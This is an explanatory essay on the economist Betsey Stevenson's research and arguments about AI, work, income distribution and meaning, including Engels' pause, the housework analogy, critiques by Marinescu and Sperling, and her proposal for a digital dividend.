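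Whether women's happiness fell relative to men's is also uncertain. In the DDB Needham Life Style Survey, the source for *'Paradoxical' decline?*, men's and women's life satisfaction fell by similar amounts between 1985 and 2005. That survey doesn't cover the 1970s, when women were still happier than men, but Stevenson and Wolfers found no sign that the relative decline stopped in the mid-1980s, so the later start doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Women's reported well-being fell in both surveys, and the dispute is about whether men's did too.

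## How did she come to write about AI, and what has she argued?

Stevenson's earliest dated work on AI is a seven-page chapter from an NBER conference held on September 13–14, 2017, two years after she left the CEA. The University of Chicago Press published it in May 2019. She doesn't say in it why she took up the subject, and it is unclear whether she presented a paper at the conference or commented on other people's papers.

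### Two questions about a future with less work

Stevenson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, separated two worries that people tend to treat as one. The first is whether a society can find "a stable and fair distribution of income" if machines do most of the work. The second is whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time without jobs. A government could solve either problem without solving the other. For example, it could give everyone a generous monthly payment and still leave many people without a fulfilling way to spend their time.

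On income, she drew on a University of Chicago panel that regularly polls economists at top American universities. In September 2017 the pollsters asked 41 of them whether robots and AI would probably bring gains large enough to compensate the workers who lost wages. Nobody disagreed, and 10% were uncertain. Whether the winners would compensate the losers is a political question, and Stevenson thought the recent record was discouraging. The top 1% of Americans had almost doubled their share of national income since 1980, to nearly 20%, while the share of the bottom half had fallen from 20% to 12%.

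The same panel was divided about jobs. Asked in 2017 whether robots and AI would substantially increase the number of workers in rich countries who are unemployed for long periods, 44% agreed, 26% disagreed and 31% were uncertain. In 2014, 76% of the panel's economists had agreed that automation had not historically reduced American employment, and few had disagreed. Stevenson thought the two results were consistent, with the 2014 answers reflecting the long run, when new jobs have had time to appear, and the 2017 answers reflecting the disruption before then. This is plausible, but the wording of the 2017 question may explain some of the difference. The economists had to assume that job training and labor market institutions stayed as they were, so even those who expected governments to respond well could have agreed.

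Stevenson pointed out that people have come to work less over the long run, though mostly not through unemployment. Rich countries almost eliminated child labor, young people stayed in education longer, and older people retired earlier and lived longer. Few people want to reverse any of this. But people who aren't working still need support, which comes from parents, taxpayers and pension schemes. The history she describes suggests that a decline in work can be an improvement if the income comes from somewhere else.

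She was less confident about the short run. Schools can prepare children for an economy with more robots, but a mid-career worker has to start again, and may resent "a definition of progress that leaves them diminished in status and income". She expected lost status to be harder to replace than lost income.

Her older interest in work at home also shaped her answer about time. Counting childcare and housework, American men were working more hours than in the 1960s, although they spent fewer hours in paid jobs. She expected AI to create more paid jobs in caring for people, and hoped that higher incomes would also let people do more unpaid care for family and friends. Part of what she imagined people doing without jobs was therefore work that employment statistics leave out.

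### Two earlier forecasts

In March 2019, two months before the chapter appeared, Stevenson told the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship that AI would change the tasks within most jobs but eliminate few jobs completely. She based this on MIT researchers' task-by-task analysis of occupations. The hearing transcript, *Small Business and the American Worker* (2019), also includes a disagreement between Stevenson and Oren Cass of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Cass argued that families and communities depend on work and that redistribution can't replace it. Stevenson said that a fall in working hours need not be bad, as long as people chose it and the gains were widely shared. She recommended more education and a national right to paid sick and family leave, which she had promoted in government.

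In a 2024 talk in San Diego, she still described AI as a tool, like the steam engine. According to the Ford School's *AI Will Cause Jobs to Evolve* (2024), she estimated that AI would probably raise GDP by between 1.1% and 8% over a decade, and thought that fewer than 6% of businesses had adopted it. She expected productivity to rise slowly because companies first have to reorganise their work around a new technology. The adoption figure is now badly out of date, but her point about reorganisation doesn't depend on it.

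### A scenario the editors set

Stevenson wrote her longest piece on AI for another NBER conference, at Stanford in September 2025. The organisers were the economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they say they asked contributors to "suspend disbelief", assume that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" already existed, and work out what would follow in their own fields. The "country of geniuses" phrase comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. So when Stevenson writes about machines that could replace all human labor, she is following the organisers' premise, not making a forecast.

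Under that premise, Stevenson describes two fears in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, neither of them about a shortage of goods. The first is that many people will miss out on the gains for a long time. The second is that even if incomes rise, society will be too slow to find new ways of giving people purpose, status and community.

Stevenson bases the first fear on a precedent that the economic historian Robert Allen named Engels' pause, the decades of early British industrialisation when output per head rose but real wages barely did. She dates it from 1760 to 1840. Labor's share of income fell, and crowding, coal smoke and poor sanitation kept death rates high in the industrial cities. By her account, the typical person born as the new technology took off had finished working before it benefited people like them. Marx and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* just as workers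 were beginning to benefit.

She argues that AI could produce a similar delay because a company can serve one more customer with an existing model at almost no extra cost. A few firms may therefore capture most of the profits well before typical wages rise.

This comparison may be too optimistic. British wages caught up partly because factories still needed workers, and in the editors' scenario employers might not. Agrawal and colleagues summarise another chapter of the same volume, in which Pascual Restrepo calculates that labor's share of income approaches zero in the long run even if people keep some economic role. Workers would not necessarily be poor, since a tiny share of an enormous income can still be a decent wage. But if they waited for the pause to end by itself, almost all the growth would go to the owners of capital.

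### What happened when machines took over the housework

Stevenson addresses the second fear with the example of the twentieth-century home. Women used to wash clothes by hand, beat rugs on lines and cook from raw ingredients. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food should have freed much of that time, but at first people came to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965, American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers combined did in 2011.

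Much of this work was no longer necessary, and many women felt that it had lost its purpose. Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name" in *The Feminine Mystique* (1963). She wanted women to keep their vacuum cleaners and use the time saved for education, civic life, creative work and, for many, a paid job. The share of women in the labor force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. Germaine Greer later said she hadn't fought to free women from vacuuming "to get them onto the board of Hoover", and objected that they were exchanging one narrow measure of worth for another.

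Stevenson expects AI to affect offices in much the same order. Managers and customers will first demand more work, done faster and with more polish, so people may be busier. Later, skilled workers may find that the abilities they were proud of no longer impress anyone, because a machine can produce acceptable work in seconds.

The housewife is a good example of someone whose work loses its point while the household keeps its income. The comparison is weakest as a guide to solving the problem, because many women found new purpose in paid jobs, which AGI would take away. The remaining solution is closer to Greer's, which is to stop measuring people by what they produce, but there is much less historical evidence that a whole society can do that. Stevenson and Wolfers also found that women's reported happiness fell over the decades in which they took on their new roles, so even the successful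 move into paid work had costs or disappointments that economists don't fully understand.

### Does work give people meaning?

Stevenson's earlier work with Wolfers implies that a widely shared boom should make people more satisfied with their lives, but it might not give them a greater sense of meaning. In Gallup World Poll data from 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had "an important purpose or meaning". Reported pride, interest and boredom had little relation to a country's income.

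The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that people in richer countries tend to report less meaning in life, but not when the countries compared are about equally religious. Economic growth could still reduce meaning if people become less religious as they get richer. Stevenson allows for something like this when she warns that the pursuit of income may crowd out churchgoing, volunteering and time with friends.

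She also uses Japanese data on *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living, which can be a family, a craft, a faith or a job. In a government survey that asks people to rate their ikigai from 0 to 10, those with higher incomes report somewhat more of it, but income is much less closely related to ikigai than to life satisfaction. Volunteering and community activity are more closely related to ikigai than income is. These data are more useful here than national averages because they compare individuals within one country, although people who already feel a sense of purpose may be more likely to volunteer.

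Stevenson went further in a keynote at the University of Michigan (recording dated December 10, 2025). She said that most American workers don't get meaning from their jobs, and that meaning comes from people's connections to one another. The Ford School's *Stevenson* (2026) reports that she supported this with the negative relation between purpose and national income.

That relation can't support the conclusion, because people in poor countries work too, often for long hours. Comparing rich and poor countries therefore doesn't show how people with jobs differ from people without them. She is more cautious in her chapter, where she writes that work is connected to meaning, perhaps more for today's knowledge workers than for anyone before them, and concludes only that income alone does little to provide meaning.

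Studies of people who stop working offer better evidence on both sides. Stevenson cites research from 2021 in which lower-income workers gained a sense of purpose when they retired. Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, cites a 2009 study by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter in her published response to the chapter, *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*. The study found that losing a job significantly increases a person's risk of dying. Marinescu takes this as a sign that being without a job makes people worse off, contrary to the simplest economic models, in which work is a burden that people accept for the pay.

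Mortality doesn't measure meaning, and laid-off workers also lose income, often for years, so money could account for some of the deaths. But retirement is a poor guide to mass unemployment too. Retirees usually expect to stop working, have a pension, and join a large group of people whom nobody blames for not working. Whether losing a job to AI would feel more like retirement or a layoff probably depends on how many other people lose their jobs, who pays them afterwards, and how others view them.

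Marinescu doubts that most jobs will disappear in the medium run, because physical work done in person is expensive to automate. She expects many people to move from intellectual to physical jobs, with spells of unemployment and lower pay on the way. She thinks governments can replace the lost income more easily than the lost meaning. She also cites a guaranteed-income trial to argue that extra money doesn't necessarily improve well-being in the long run. That point challenges Stevenson's first answer as well as her second, since the case for sharing the gains rests largely on income making people more satisfied.

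Marinescu accepts that people could find their ikigai without a job, but worries that nothing would encourage them to pursue it the way wages encourage them to work. Her example is the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care and takes photographs of trees. She says his attitude matters, not his job, though much of what she admires is how he does that job.

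Stevenson's example of men who lost manual work fits Marinescu's concern. Stevenson writes that many of them also withdrew as partners, parents, neighbors and volunteers. If so, even a dull job can support meaning indirectly, by keeping people in the roles that give them purpose. This is perhaps the most useful form of her argument, because researchers could measure whether people who worked at a factory or office are still coaching, volunteering and looking after their families a few years after it closes.

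### Taxing AI and paying a dividend

The NBER doesn't allow policy recommendations in its volumes, so Stevenson made hers elsewhere, including in an essay called "What's There to Fear in a World with Transformative AI?" The rest of the title is her answer, that good policy would leave nothing to fear. The essay appeared in December 2025 in the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, a series modelled on the *Federalist Papers* in which specialists from several fields write about technology and society. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) describes the volume's subject as a transformation comparable to the Industrial Revolution but much faster and wider. Stevenson's argument is less optimistic than her title, since she thinks AI can improve well-being only if society keeps the distribution of income fair and stable.

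In the Michigan keynote she proposed lowering taxes on workers and raising them on capital such as AI. Her reason is that taxes affect whether AI can do a person's work "cheaper than the human is willing to do it for". She thinks policymakers neglect this question and ask instead whether AI can do the work at all. Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo that the United States taxes labor at about 26% and software and equipment at about 5%.

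Suppose a worker wants $74 after tax for a task. If tax takes 26% of what the employer spends, the employer must spend $100. If tax took 5%, the same worker would cost about $78. Software that did the task for $90 would replace the worker in the first case but not the second. Once the software costs $10, no realistic tax change will save the job, and the worker needs another source of income.

Stevenson proposes a digital dividend. Governments would tax the use of data and the "rents" of very profitable digital and AI firms, meaning profits beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. They would then pay the money to the public at regular intervals. Her model is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which gives residents a yearly share of the state's oil revenue. She says the shared resource in her plan would be data, computing power and knowledge built on "centuries of public and private investment".

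Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under President Clinton, opposes equal payments on the Alaskan model. He argues that they give the same amount to people in very different circumstances and use up money that could fill specific gaps in wages, childcare, health care and paid leave. He would rather pay for millions of new jobs helping others, such as care workers, school counselors and advisers for people leaving prison. By his figures, the government could fund or subsidise 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each, add large payments for childcare, wages and retraining, and still spend about $1 trillion a year less than leading proposals for a universal basic income. A digital dividend could be much smaller than those proposals, because it would pay out only what the taxes raised, but the government would still have to choose between spreading the money evenly and targeting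 it.

Stevenson's research on income partly supports Sperling here. Suppose a government has $2,000 to share between someone who earns $20,000 and someone who earns $200,000. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, giving all $2,000 to the poorer person raises the pair's combined well-being by almost 80% more than giving each of them $1,000. An equal dividend is still far better for the poorer person than letting shareholders keep the money, but it isn't the best way to spend it.

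Her stronger argument for equal payments is about ownership. According to the Ford School, she said that people contribute their data, so they should get "a dividend from that shared resource". On this view the payment is not welfare, and a rich person has the same claim to it as a poor one. But Alaska owns its oil, while private companies paid for much of what makes AI valuable, so the size of the public's share is open to dispute.

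Stevenson and Sperling also disagree about work. Sperling wants policy to favor paid jobs because he thinks people need to contribute. He cites polling in which Americans preferred, by two to one, that aid in a world of robots depend on some effort or contribution. He would count serious unpaid care as a contribution and might support paying for some of it. Stevenson wants people to be able to provide such care without having to make it a job.

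### Her statements in 2026

The Ford School's January 2026 account of Stevenson's views is more urgent than her 2019 Senate testimony. In 2019 she expected AI to eliminate few jobs completely, but by 2026 she was confident that it would replace human labor in several sectors. The school's summary of her case describes entry-level jobs disappearing far faster than society can train new workers. She still thought people could adapt by learning skills for jobs that machines can't yet fully do, but she no longer thought this would be enough without new policy.

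She has also made the argument on podcasts. In *Finding Meaning (and Money) in the AI Age*, an undated episode of Jacob Goldstein's Pushkin podcast *What's Your Problem?*, she discusses Engels' pause, household appliances and how AI has changed life for college students, and argues for taxing AI firms and giving the proceeds to the public. Kotlikoff released her latest long interview on AI and jobs on September 29, 2026.
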